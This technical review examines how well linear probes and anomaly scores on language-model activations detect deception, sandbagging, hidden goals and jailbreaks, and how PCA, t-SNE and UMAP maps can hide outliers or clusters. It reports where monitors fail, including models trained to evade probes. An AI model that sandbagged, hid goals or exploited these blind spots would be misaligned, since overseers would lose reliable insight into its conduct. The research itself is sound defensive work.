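Passing uncertain cases to a slower, more accurate checker can reduce the amount of reading. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Sending about 8% of the prompts to a language model gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

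### From instructed lies to realistic deception

Early results suggested that a simple probe's ranking of responses could hold in new settings. Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave dangerously when a hidden trigger appears. Probes trained on generic pairs, in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked if it is doing something dangerous, predicted this behaviour with AUROCs above 0.99.

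Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to an audit in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on two kinds of data. The first was responses to simple role-play scenarios, and the second paired each factual statement with both an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be deceptive. The researchers supplied the statement, so the response had the same words under both instructions. They also left out the last five tokens of the response, which kept the probe from relying on whether the statement turned out to be true.

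Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes on responses in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did poorly on safety tests. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, only about 1% of flags would be correct, even with 99% of deceptive responses caught.

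If the threshold is set on ordinary chat, the false-alarm rate may be much higher in the situations that most need monitoring, because an honest answer about insider trading may score higher than an honest answer about cooking. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) instead set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers within each test dataset. None of the six detectors they checked this way caught half of the lies on any of four models.

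A single AUROC for mixed data can hide a similar weakness. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with AUROCs of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Over 90% of the deceptive test responses came from prompts that told the model to deceive. At its operating threshold, the detector flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the smaller model and 2% of those from the larger one. The missed lies are the ones that matter most in an audit, but they were subtle, so the low detection rates may be due as much to their difficulty as to the detector.

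### Rankings that reverse

An independent replication from August 2026 applied a similar method to five smaller models, three Llama and two Gemma, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used three of the datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. For each model, it tested one probe per dataset on held-out responses from that dataset and on the other two datasets.

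Within datasets, each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across datasets, the mean of the 30 tests was 0.468, slightly worse than chance. The probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. An auditor using one of these probes to choose what to read would have seen most of the honest responses first. Without those five tests, the mean is still only about 0.52.

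A probe that ranks deceptive responses above honest ones on one dataset can do the reverse on another. Suppose activations have two relevant components, one that reflects deception and one that reflects style, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. In the role-play data, deceptive responses average 1 higher than honest ones on the deception component and 2 higher on the style component. In the sandbagging data, they average 1 higher on deception but 2 lower on style. The best linear probe for the role-play data gives style twice the weight of deception, so on the sandbagging data it scores deceptive responses lower than honest ones on average.

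| Probe trained on role-play | AUROC on role-play | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Both components | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Deception component only | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The probe that performs better on the training data performs much worse than the other on new data. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.83 on sandbagging, but the auditor would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to reverse them.

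In the real data, format may have the same role as style, because the role-play responses are free dialogue and the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions. Sandbagging probes scored 0.99 to 1.00 on their own dataset even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which also suggests they used a shortcut.

A follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B tested the effect of format by replacing each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that contained only the chosen answer. This raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 when the probe used the average over the whole response, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 when the probe used only the last four tokens. The choice of tokens can therefore determine whether a ranking looks reversed. Replacing the responses also removed the model's reasoning, so the changes in AUROC can't be attributed to format alone.

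The replication is also seriously limited because the 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses, and the smaller models only processed the text. Their activations may reflect how they represent another model's deception, or merely its wording. The results don't contradict those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on the larger model, because nobody repeated the full set of cross-dataset tests on that model.

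### Changes of style and the number of directions

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examined style more directly in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when Kumar changed the style of the text in eight ways. After training on data with varied styles, the probes had average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen, so narrow training data caused much of the fragility.

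Kumar also tested how many dimensions a probe needs to recover the signal. One-dimensional probes had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered it. Yet a permutation test found no statistically significant deception subspace in any single domain. Kumar attributes this to deception being spread over many features, each too weak to pass the test alone.

Needing several dimensions doesn't rule out a ranking along one axis. If a linear probe reads five directions $v_1, \dots, v_5$ and gives them weights $a_1, \dots, a_5$, then

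$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} a_j (v_j \cdot x) = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{5} a_j v_j\Big) \cdot x$$

The sum on the right is a single direction, so a map that uses it as an axis preserves the probe's full ranking. In practice, it is difficult to find weights that work on new data. Training on varied styles helped Kumar's probes with new styles, but the probes failed to transfer between domains. Kumar attributes that failure to the geometry of the representations rather than to a poor choice of layer.

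### Choosing components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars asked whether a probe would transfer better if it could use only some of the directions in its training data. They drew their small sets of principal components, described in the previous section, from the first 100 components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations on role-play responses. With all the coordinates, the probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging and 0.706 on reports in which the model could hide insider trading. On a third dataset, in which the model had to answer a direct question about insider trading it had already hidden, the AUROC was 0.874.

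They searched for better sets in three steps.

1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each of the 100 components in turn. Each time, train a probe on the role-play labels using only the chosen components, and measure its AUROC on labelled responses from the target dataset.
3. Keep the component that helps most, and repeat until no addition raises the AUROC by more than 0.001.

On average, the search kept 15 components for the insider-trading reports, 8 for the direct question and 14 for sandbagging. None of the sets that Yoo and Skapars list includes any of the first five components, and the set for the direct question starts at component 28. This helps explain why the top components by variance did so much worse on the two harder datasets. A PCA map of the first two components would not have helped, because it would show no part of these transferable sets.

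Two other ways of choosing components also failed. A probe using only the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred about as poorly as one using the full set of coordinates. A probe using the components that best separated the target classes, with weights learned from role-play, did worse than chance on sandbagging. A component can separate the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions, as style does in the two-component example, and a probe trained on one dataset then misranks the other.

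The label-guided search needs examples of the deception the auditor hopes to detect, so its scores are an upper bound. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried a method that uses no target data. For each component, a language model read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating was 6, and 19 components received it twice.

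| Components available to the probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All original coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Set chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Choosing from descriptions closed 78% of the gap on the reports but only 25% on sandbagging. A probe on the other 81 components did worse than one on the chosen 19, which suggests that the descriptions were informative. For example, component 62, which contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, received a 6. Component 9, which mainly separated talk about medical leave from talk about projects, received a 3, yet the label-guided search chose it for two of the three targets. Either the description left out something useful or the search chose the component because of a chance pattern in the data.

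These results come from one model, one layer and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars also didn't remove the chosen components while the model was running, so they have no causal evidence that the model uses those components when it deceives.

Their baseline score for transfer from role-play to sandbagging was also much higher than the August replication's, at 0.606 versus 0.157 on the same model. They used layer 15 of 32, while the replication used roughly layer 9. The two studies also scaled the activations differently and kept different responses. Transfer scores are therefore hard to interpret without these details.

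### One deception axis or many

Poor transfer could mean that no common deception axis exists, or that researchers have trained their probes on data too narrow to reveal one. No component appears in all three of the sets that Yoo and Skapars found, but this is only weak evidence against a common axis, since the search may choose arbitrarily among components that carry similar information.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue against a universal deception detector in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and deceptive instructions, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

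| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| The instructions of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.689 |
| The single best probe on validation data | 0.721 |
| The best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic because it takes the highest of many scores for each dataset. To check this, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. That probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. In artificial datasets for the 16 types, the matching probe was among the best three in only 8 cases. Specialised probes seem to help, but their specialities overlap heavily. All of them learned from sets of only about 200 short factual statements, so the experiment doesn't show what a probe with much broader training data could do.

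Some lies have little in common with the usual training examples. Al Zami and colleagues studied cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question it can answer. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe from the benchmark they used had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies. A probe trained in the same way at the middle layer ranked them well but flagged none of them at the standard threshold, because a good ranking within one dataset doesn't determine where the scores fall relative to that threshold.

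Wording can also make a ranking look better than it is. Checking only whether the reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916, because most of the lies were denials. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." At the middle layer, the directions they had built from honest and deceptive role-play separated these no better than random directions did. A different direction, built by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, separated such lies from honest denials clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

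Most of the failed probes were trained on only one kind of lie, which is a reason to use broader data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and finds that they differ most in the make-up of their training data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that the types of lie in the training data substantially change what a probe can detect, while more complex probes help only in some cases. Varying only the topic of the lies is a weak test. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography ranked lies about science and history perfectly, but all the lies followed one template, so the probe may have learned the template instead.

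Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found that the choice of training data affects how well a probe transfers, even when two kinds of deception share part of their representation. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.011 for random directions. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best result for training on instructed deception and testing on spontaneous deception was 0.918. Developers mostly train on instructed lies because they are easy to produce, but this result suggests that spontaneous lies, though rarer, make better training data.

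In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two views, proposing that general and specific truth directions both exist. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or fictional truth, transferred well to the others. The same probes did barely better than chance on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, with AUROCs around 0.55. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general direction exists even though training on one dataset didn't find it.

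Ying and colleagues could also explain which probes transferred. They compared two probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ with a cosine similarity that takes account of $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the test data:

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test responses. It accounted for 98% of the variation in cross-dataset AUROC, while plain cosine similarity accounted for 56%. Plain cosine also counts differences along directions in which the activations hardly vary, and these can't affect the ranking. But an auditor can't use the measure to predict transfer to an unknown kind of lie, because $w_B$ comes from a probe trained on labelled examples of that kind. The joint probe has the same limitation, since its training data included every kind of lie in the test.

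Training probes on more data improves detection even on kinds of example that were not in the training set. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources. As probes were trained on more of these transcripts, detection improved in a separate test where agents carried out hidden harmful tasks, and the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987. It also reached an AUROC of 0.995 in distinguishing a model that falsely denied having a hidden goal from one that gave the same denial truthfully. Earlier probes did poorly on models trained to lie in *Did you lie?* (2026), with median accuracies of 0.52 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

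That is strong evidence that narrow data caused many of the earlier failures, but it doesn't show that deception lies along a single axis. Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe is a small neural network that combines activations from many tokens and six layers. An auditor can still plot its score on one axis of a map, but that axis isn't a direction in activation space, so the map isn't a linear projection.

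The evidence mostly favours Ying and colleagues' middle position. Broad training can produce a ranking that holds across many kinds of deception, but nobody can be sure it will hold for a new one. To estimate this risk, an auditor can leave one kind of deception out of training, test the probe on it, and repeat this for each kind. The lowest AUROC is more informative than the average, because an average of 0.9 could include a kind of deception for which the ranking is reversed. The ranking also needs retesting whenever the model changes, especially if developers train the model against the probe. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that such training can teach a model to hide its deception from the probe.

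If no single probe passes, the auditor can run several specialised ones, though this adds false alarms. Sixteen probes that each wrongly flag 1% of honest responses would together flag about 15% of them if their errors were independent. To avoid this, the auditor can use honest responses to put all the scores on a common scale, rank each new response by its highest score, and set one threshold for that ranking.

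## Finding rare and extreme cases

An auditor can look for dangers that nobody has labelled by searching for responses whose activations lie far from all the others. If a model plans sabotage in three responses out of 10,000, those three may be outliers even if no probe for sabotage exists. A map used for this search has to keep outliers far from the other points, which t-SNE and PCA can both fail to do.

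### Why t-SNE pulls outliers in

Bergam and colleagues define an outlier number $\alpha$ that measures how extreme the most extreme point in a dataset is. For a point $x_0$, find the widest empty gap between two parallel hyperplanes that has $x_0$ on one side and all other points on the other. Divide its width by the diameter of the other points, which is the largest distance between any two of them. The outlier number is the highest ratio that any point reaches:

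$$\alpha = \max_{x_0} \frac{\text{width of the gap}}{\max(1,\ \text{diameter of the other points})}$$

If 999 points lie between 0 and 10 on a line and one more lies at 70, the gap is 60 wide and $\alpha$ is 6.

Bergam and colleagues prove that no stationary t-SNE map of a large dataset has an outlier number above about 3.27. A map is stationary when the forces on every point balance, so t-SNE stops moving the points. The limit holds for every perplexity and every input, however large the outlier number is in the full space.

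This happens because t-SNE gives every point a minimum total affinity. The affinities around each point add up to 1 even if it is isolated, so after the averaging step the outlier's total affinity is at least $1/(2n)$, half that of an average point. Affinities in the map have no such minimum and shrink roughly with the square of the distance. On a map many units wide, an outlier ten diameters away from the rest would have a total affinity of at most about $1/(100n)$, a fiftieth of the minimum. t-SNE reduces this mismatch by pulling the point in.

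A point 3.27 diameters away would still be easy to spot, so the theorem alone doesn't show that t-SNE hides outliers. The experiments are more worrying because t-SNE maps rarely had outlier numbers above 0.2, and some placed the outliers in the middle of the other points.

One experiment used 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, with 30 measurements each. For each fraudulent transaction, some hyperplane separated it from all the legitimate ones. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the legitimate transactions on the map, while t-SNE mixed them together. The data suited PCA because each transaction had only 30 measurements, whereas activations have thousands of coordinates, and because frauds made up 1% of the sample but only 0.17% of the full dataset.

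A test on text gave a similar result for t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues added about 1,100 distant outliers to a set of 2,225 BBC news articles, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers. In the t-SNE map, the articles' topic clusters looked as distinct as before, and the outliers blended into them. UMAP also absorbed outliers and tended to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often left them at the edge.

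These findings seem to contradict the advice from Jeon and colleagues that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for identifying outliers, but the two groups define "outlier" differently. In Jeon and colleagues' task, an analyst counts the outliers on a map or decides whether a point belongs to a cluster, often to find doubtful class labels. A response halfway between two clusters is an outlier in this sense, but not for Bergam and colleagues, because no hyperplane separates it from both clusters at once. An auditor looking for extreme behaviour needs Bergam and colleagues' definition, which is based on distance. The fraud experiment also casts some doubt on the advice, since an analyst would have mistaken many of the frauds for ordinary members of a group.

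### The axis that PCA drops

PCA does not pull outliers in, but it can drop the only axis on which they stand out. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 responses, and their activations have a variance of 1 along each of 4,095 axes. The last axis is empty, except that one response lies 50 units out along it. If $m$ responses out of $n$ lie at a distance $a$ along an otherwise empty axis, and $m$ is small, they give it a variance of about

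$$\frac{m a^2}{n}$$

In this example, the variance along the unusual axis is 2,500/10,000, or 0.25. Every ordinary axis has four times as much variance, so PCA ranks the unusual axis last and it doesn't appear on the map.

The response would have to be more than 100 units out for its axis to have more variance than the ordinary ones. In real activations, the second component may have a variance of 100 because of topic or format, and a single response would have to be 1,000 units out to displace it. Outliers are easier to see in small samples. Among 100 responses, the original response would add 25 to the variance and dominate the map. An auditor who draws many small PCA maps may therefore find outliers that don't show up in one large map, although calculating a score in the full space is more reliable.

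### Reconstruction error and the outlier map

The reconstruction error is the distance from an activation to the plane that PCA plots. It measures everything about the activation that the map leaves out. Statisticians call it the orthogonal distance and pair it with a score distance, which measures how unusual the activation's position is within the plane. With $t_{ij} = v_j \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})$ as the coordinate of activation $i$ on component $j$, and $k$ components, the two distances are

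$$\mathrm{OD}_i = \Big\| x_i - \bar{x} - \sum_{j=1}^{k} t_{ij} v_j \Big\|, \qquad \mathrm{SD}_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{t_{ij}^2}{\lambda_j}}$$

Plotting one against the other gives an outlier map, which *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) uses to sort points into four types. Regular points have small values on both axes. Bad leverage points have large values on both and can tilt the components towards themselves. Good leverage points are extreme only within the plane, while orthogonal outliers are extreme only outside it and so look regular on an ordinary PCA map. The response 50 units out is an orthogonal outlier, with an orthogonal distance of about 81, compared with about 64 for ordinary responses.

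The outlier map is a two-dimensional map designed to preserve outlyingness, and it preserves almost nothing else. It plots two distances for each point. In an example from *Interactive and Robust PCA Graphics with FSDA in MATLAB* (2026), where the points are labeled with Italian cities, Milan is extreme on both distances and Bolzano mainly on the orthogonal one. Three groups visible in other plots of the same data don't appear on the outlier map. The software combines the two distances into one score and sets the threshold so that the chance of any false flag in the dataset is about 1%. With 10,000 responses, each may then have only a one-in-a-million chance of being falsely flagged. This calculation assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which activations need not follow, so it is safer to set the threshold using held-out ordinary responses.

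### Mahalanobis distance and neighbour distance

Reconstruction error adds up thousands of ordinary differences, so it misses a response that is only 5 units out along the empty axis. Mahalanobis distance can catch it because 5 units is a great deal on an axis where nothing else varies. But the spread on that axis is zero among ordinary responses, so the auditor has to regularise the covariance matrix $C$, for example by mixing it with a simple target matrix $T$ such as the identity:

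$$C_\rho = (1 - \rho)\, C + \rho\, T$$

A small $\rho$ gives heavy weight to low-variance directions, including ones whose variance looks low only because the sample is small. A large $\rho$ makes the score behave more like ordinary distance from the mean.

The third score is the distance to the nearest neighbour, or the $k$-th nearest, in the full space. It does not assume that the data form a single cloud, so it can flag a response between two clusters even if that response is close to the overall mean. However, near-identical outliers are one another's neighbours. If a model gives the same dangerous answer five times, each copy has four others beside it, so $k$ must be at least 5 for the score to flag them.

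The table compares the three scores in the example, assuming that the auditor fits them to ordinary responses, knows the true variances, and adds 0.01 to each variance as regularisation.

| Score | Ordinary response | 5 units out | 50 units out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error outside the first two components | 64 | 64 | 81 |
| Regularised Mahalanobis distance | 64 | 81 | 504 |
| Distance to the nearest of 10,000 ordinary responses | 87 | 87 | 100 |

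Ordinary responses vary by less than 1 on each score, so all three detect the response 50 units out, but only Mahalanobis distance detects the one 5 units out. It has this advantage only when responses normally vary little along the unusual axis. All three would miss a response 5 units out along an axis with a variance of 100.

Outliers can also go undetected if they are in the data used to fit the mean and covariance, an effect known as masking. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give the example of five measurements, 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 63.1 and 6.28, where the fourth has a misplaced decimal point. The error shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, so it lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, the maximum possible for any one of five values. If its deviation is instead measured from the median and divided by the typical deviation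 from the median, the score is 1,277.5.

The same happens in several dimensions. Among 28 animal species plotted by body and brain weight, three dinosaurs stretched the covariance so much that their Mahalanobis distances looked unremarkable. A robust method that fits the mean and covariance to the most compact subset of the data identified all three. This method needs more points than dimensions and works best with at least five times as many points as dimensions. For more than about 20 dimensions, Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend robust principal components or a regularised version. An auditor who has responses known to be ordinary can avoid most of the problem by fitting the scores to those alone.

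New responses also get larger Mahalanobis distances than the responses used for fitting, even if both come from the same population. With 10,000 responses, 4,096 coordinates and no regularisation, the typical distance is 64 for fitted responses and about 83 for new ones. An auditor who set the threshold from the fitted responses would flag nearly every new response as an outlier.

### Results on language-model activations

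Anomaly scores work on language models, but unevenly. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted the detectors only to easy questions with the first set of names, then tested them on harder questions with new names from both sets. Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, did slightly better, at 0.846 and 0.762.

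These averages conceal large differences between tasks. The mean AUROC across all detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for arithmetic, but for judging whether a text was positive or negative, it was only 0.49 on Mistral and 0.53 on Llama. The models had clearly learned the faulty rule for that task, so a change in behaviour doesn't always produce outlying activations. Using both scores would have helped little, because their AUROCs correlated at 0.97 across datasets and layers.

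Larger reference sets don't remove the need for labels. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) used about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models and tested whether harmful requests, hateful text and adversarial attacks stood out. On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.893. Their own detectors, which convert activations to sparse-autoencoder features and compare each response with the nearest group of safe ones, scored only slightly higher, at 0.904 and 0.909. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe examples, Mahalanobis distance caught 41% to 64% of the unsafe ones, compared with 91% to 96% for a probe trained on labelled unsafe data.

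A single threshold can also flag very different shares of examples from different topics. On Llama 3 8B, the threshold that flagged 5% of safe examples overall flagged none in 71 of 98 groups and more than half in seven others. Responses on an unusual but harmless topic could therefore fill the top of the auditor's reading list.

Some evidence supports looking for anomalies in directions where activations normally vary little. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measured how the activation at the last prompt token changes from each layer to the next. They report that the most informative anomalies appear in coordinates that hardly vary on clean inputs, so they divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. This simplified Mahalanobis distance needs no matrix inverse and works with only 200 clean examples.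 However, it ignores correlations, so it can miss a response in which one coordinate is high and another is low when the two normally rise together. Each value can be normal on its own even if the combination is very unusual.

The method flagged 92% to 100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests on models with hidden triggers, it also flagged 12% to 16% of clean inputs on average, which is too many to use the flagged inputs as a reading list of rare behaviour without a second check.

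### When an outlier is only odd text

An outlier is often just a kind of text that the reference set lacks. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, with Mahalanobis distance measured on that model's activations. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, adding the distance raised the average share of failures caught from 38.8% to 44.8% across seven kinds of failure absent from the training data. The combination also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none of them.

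Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut that figure to 7.6% and left the average detection rate unchanged. But the benchmark contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't show whether those 20 examples also made harmful Swahili responses look normal.

Harmless text can even look stranger than harmful text. When Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless text to their test, one of their detectors flagged between 12% and 92% of it, depending on the model. On three of the six models, the AUROC for unsafe text fell below 0.5. They then adjusted the scores within each group using labels for 1% of the unsafe and 1% of the new harmless examples. This raised the AUROC to at least 0.962, but the labels came from the same sources as the test data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the adjustment would work on another unfamiliar topic.

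Dangerous responses can also look ordinary. In some of Feng and colleagues' conversations, the assistant lied about nonexistent tools or failed tool calls. The guard model caught 0.6% of these conversations, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised the rate only to 2.7%. Their PCA map, made from a different guard model, helps explain which failures the distance detects. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe, and the distance brought the largest relative gains for datasets far from that line. However, relative gains can mislead when the initial detection rate is near zero. On the first guard model, detection of insecure code rose from 0% to 1.8%, while detection of jailbreaks rose from 46.3% to 64.7%.

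Outlier scores are therefore most useful for deciding what a person should read. An auditor can proceed as follows.

1. Collect ordinary responses that cover the languages, topics and formats the model meets in use, and hold some of them out.
2. Fit the principal components and the regularised covariance to the rest, after removing tokens with very long vectors.
3. Compute all three scores for the audited and held-out responses, and draw the outlier map with both sets on it.
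4. Read the most extreme responses on each score, because a response can rank high on one and low on another.
5. When a harmless kind of text fills the list, add a few examples of it to the reference set and repeat, but keep reading a random sample of that kind.
6. Plant some known dangerous responses among the audited ones, in ordinary wording and format, and record how many reach the top of the list.

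## Searching for unknown groups

Outlier scores can miss a dangerous behaviour that is fairly common. If 200 of 10,000 responses show it, their activations may lie close to one another and not far from the rest, so none gets a high outlier score. An auditor without labels for the behaviour has to find the 200 responses as a group. A map for this search must keep neighbouring activations together so that members of a group appear together. It must also not show gaps that don't exist in the activations, because readers take separate clusters of points for groups.

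t-SNE and UMAP are good at keeping neighbours together, but they can also break up continuous data. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 20,300 cells from growing primate brain tissue, which varied mainly with the age of the tissue. Both methods highlighted separate clusters and did not show the continuous development. On maps of human genomes, both can place a child of parents from different continents inside one cluster instead of between two. The number of islands also depends on the method. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated broad topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasised sub-topics such as individual countries.

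### Why t-SNE cannot show how strong a cluster is

A cluster is strong if its members are much closer to one another than to other points. Suppose that activations form two clusters, with a squared distance of 1 between any two members of the same cluster and 4 between members of different clusters. Now add a constant $C$ to every squared distance. As in the earlier example with three neighbours, this multiplies all the weights around a point by the same factor, which cancels in the affinities:

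$$P_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-C/(2\sigma_i^2)}\, e^{-d_{ij}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-C/(2\sigma_i^2)}\, e^{-d_{ik}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}}$$

This holds for any width $\sigma_i$, so the entropy of the affinities also stays the same, and the perplexity setting gives the same widths as before.

| | Squared distance within a cluster | Squared distance between clusters | Ratio of distances | Silhouette score |
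|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| After adding 100 | 101 | 104 | 1.015 | 0.015 |

Both datasets give the same map, although the gap between the clusters is large in one and tiny in the other.

The same property also makes t-SNE useful. When $D$ is large, independent noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $D$ coordinates raises every squared distance by nearly the same amount, about $2Ds^2$. This increase has little effect on t-SNE, but MDS fits its map to the increased distances, which blurs the groups. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the dimension rose, but the t-SNE maps hardly changed. Clusters with a low silhouette score can also matter a great deal. The earlier clouds of honest and deceptive responses scored near zero, yet a flat boundary separated them almost perfectly.

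### Same map from different data, and different maps from similar data

Bergam and colleagues' theorem on impostor datasets, mentioned earlier, applies to any dataset with a silhouette score of $S$ whose clusters each have at least two points. For every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, such a dataset has an impostor with a score of $\varepsilon S$ and the same maps at every perplexity. Even a map with two perfectly compact clusters, which has a silhouette score of 1, can be the best possible map for data with any score between 0 and 1.

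They built such an impostor for 2,638 blood cells by shrinking all the squared distances, adding 1 to each, and finding points that fit the result. The impostor was almost indistinguishable from the real cells on the map. The impostor kept the order of all distances, so every cell had the same nearest neighbours as before. The groups on the map therefore reflect a real ordering of distances in both datasets, but a reader can't tell from the map how much those distances differ.

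An exact impostor can need one fewer dimension than there are points, so 10,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates generally have no exact impostor in the same space. Analysts also often reduce data with PCA before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact cancellation. Even then, Bergam and colleagues found datasets with similar maps and very different cluster strengths.

Another theorem covers the reverse case, in which nearly identical datasets produce very different maps. For any two maps of $n$ points that t-SNE can produce, and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there are two datasets whose corresponding squared distances differ by at most about a fraction $\varepsilon$. One map is a t-SNE solution for the first dataset, and the other is a solution for the second. All the points in both datasets are nearly equidistant, as activations in thousands of dimensions often are. Bergam and colleagues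 chose the small differences deliberately. Random noise would rarely produce tidy clusters, but a small, consistent difference in formatting could.

### A single inserted point

In the earlier example, adding one point at the mean of 400 points in 2,000 dimensions hid two clusters. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the clusters are close together, two points in the same cluster are about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the added point. The added point therefore receives some of the affinity that would otherwise go to other members of the cluster. Its share grows as the perplexity falls, reaching 100% at a perplexity of 1.

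For that extreme setting, Bergam and colleagues prove that one extra point can make a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 and a dataset with no clusters give identical maps. At ordinary settings, a single point still disrupted the t-SNE maps of 5,000 points. On the map of 2,225 BBC articles, adding 220 points between the topics could halve the silhouette score.

Auditors can cause this problem by adding the average of each class to the data as a landmark, so it's safer to leave averages out when fitting the map. Long responses may have a similar effect, because averaging over many tokens cancels more of the variation and leaves the result closer to the overall mean. To find such points, the auditor can count how often each activation appears among the nearest neighbours of the others. An activation that is a near neighbour of thousands of others is worth inspecting, and the auditor can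 redraw the map without it.

### How far UMAP shares these faults

UMAP subtracts the distance to a point's nearest neighbour before it computes the weights around that point, so adding the same constant to every distance does not change the weights. For example, distances of 1 and 2 could become 101 and 102 and UMAP would still build the same graph. In t-SNE, the weights stay the same when a constant is added to the squared distances instead.

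In the experiments by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP gave similar-looking clusters for the blood cells and their impostor, but in different positions. Small changes to 200 equidistant points changed its maps as drastically as they changed t-SNE's. UMAP was less sensitive to a single inserted point, but several could considerably change the shapes of its clusters. An auditor therefore can't read the strength of a cluster from a UMAP map either.

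### The dispute over single-cell maps

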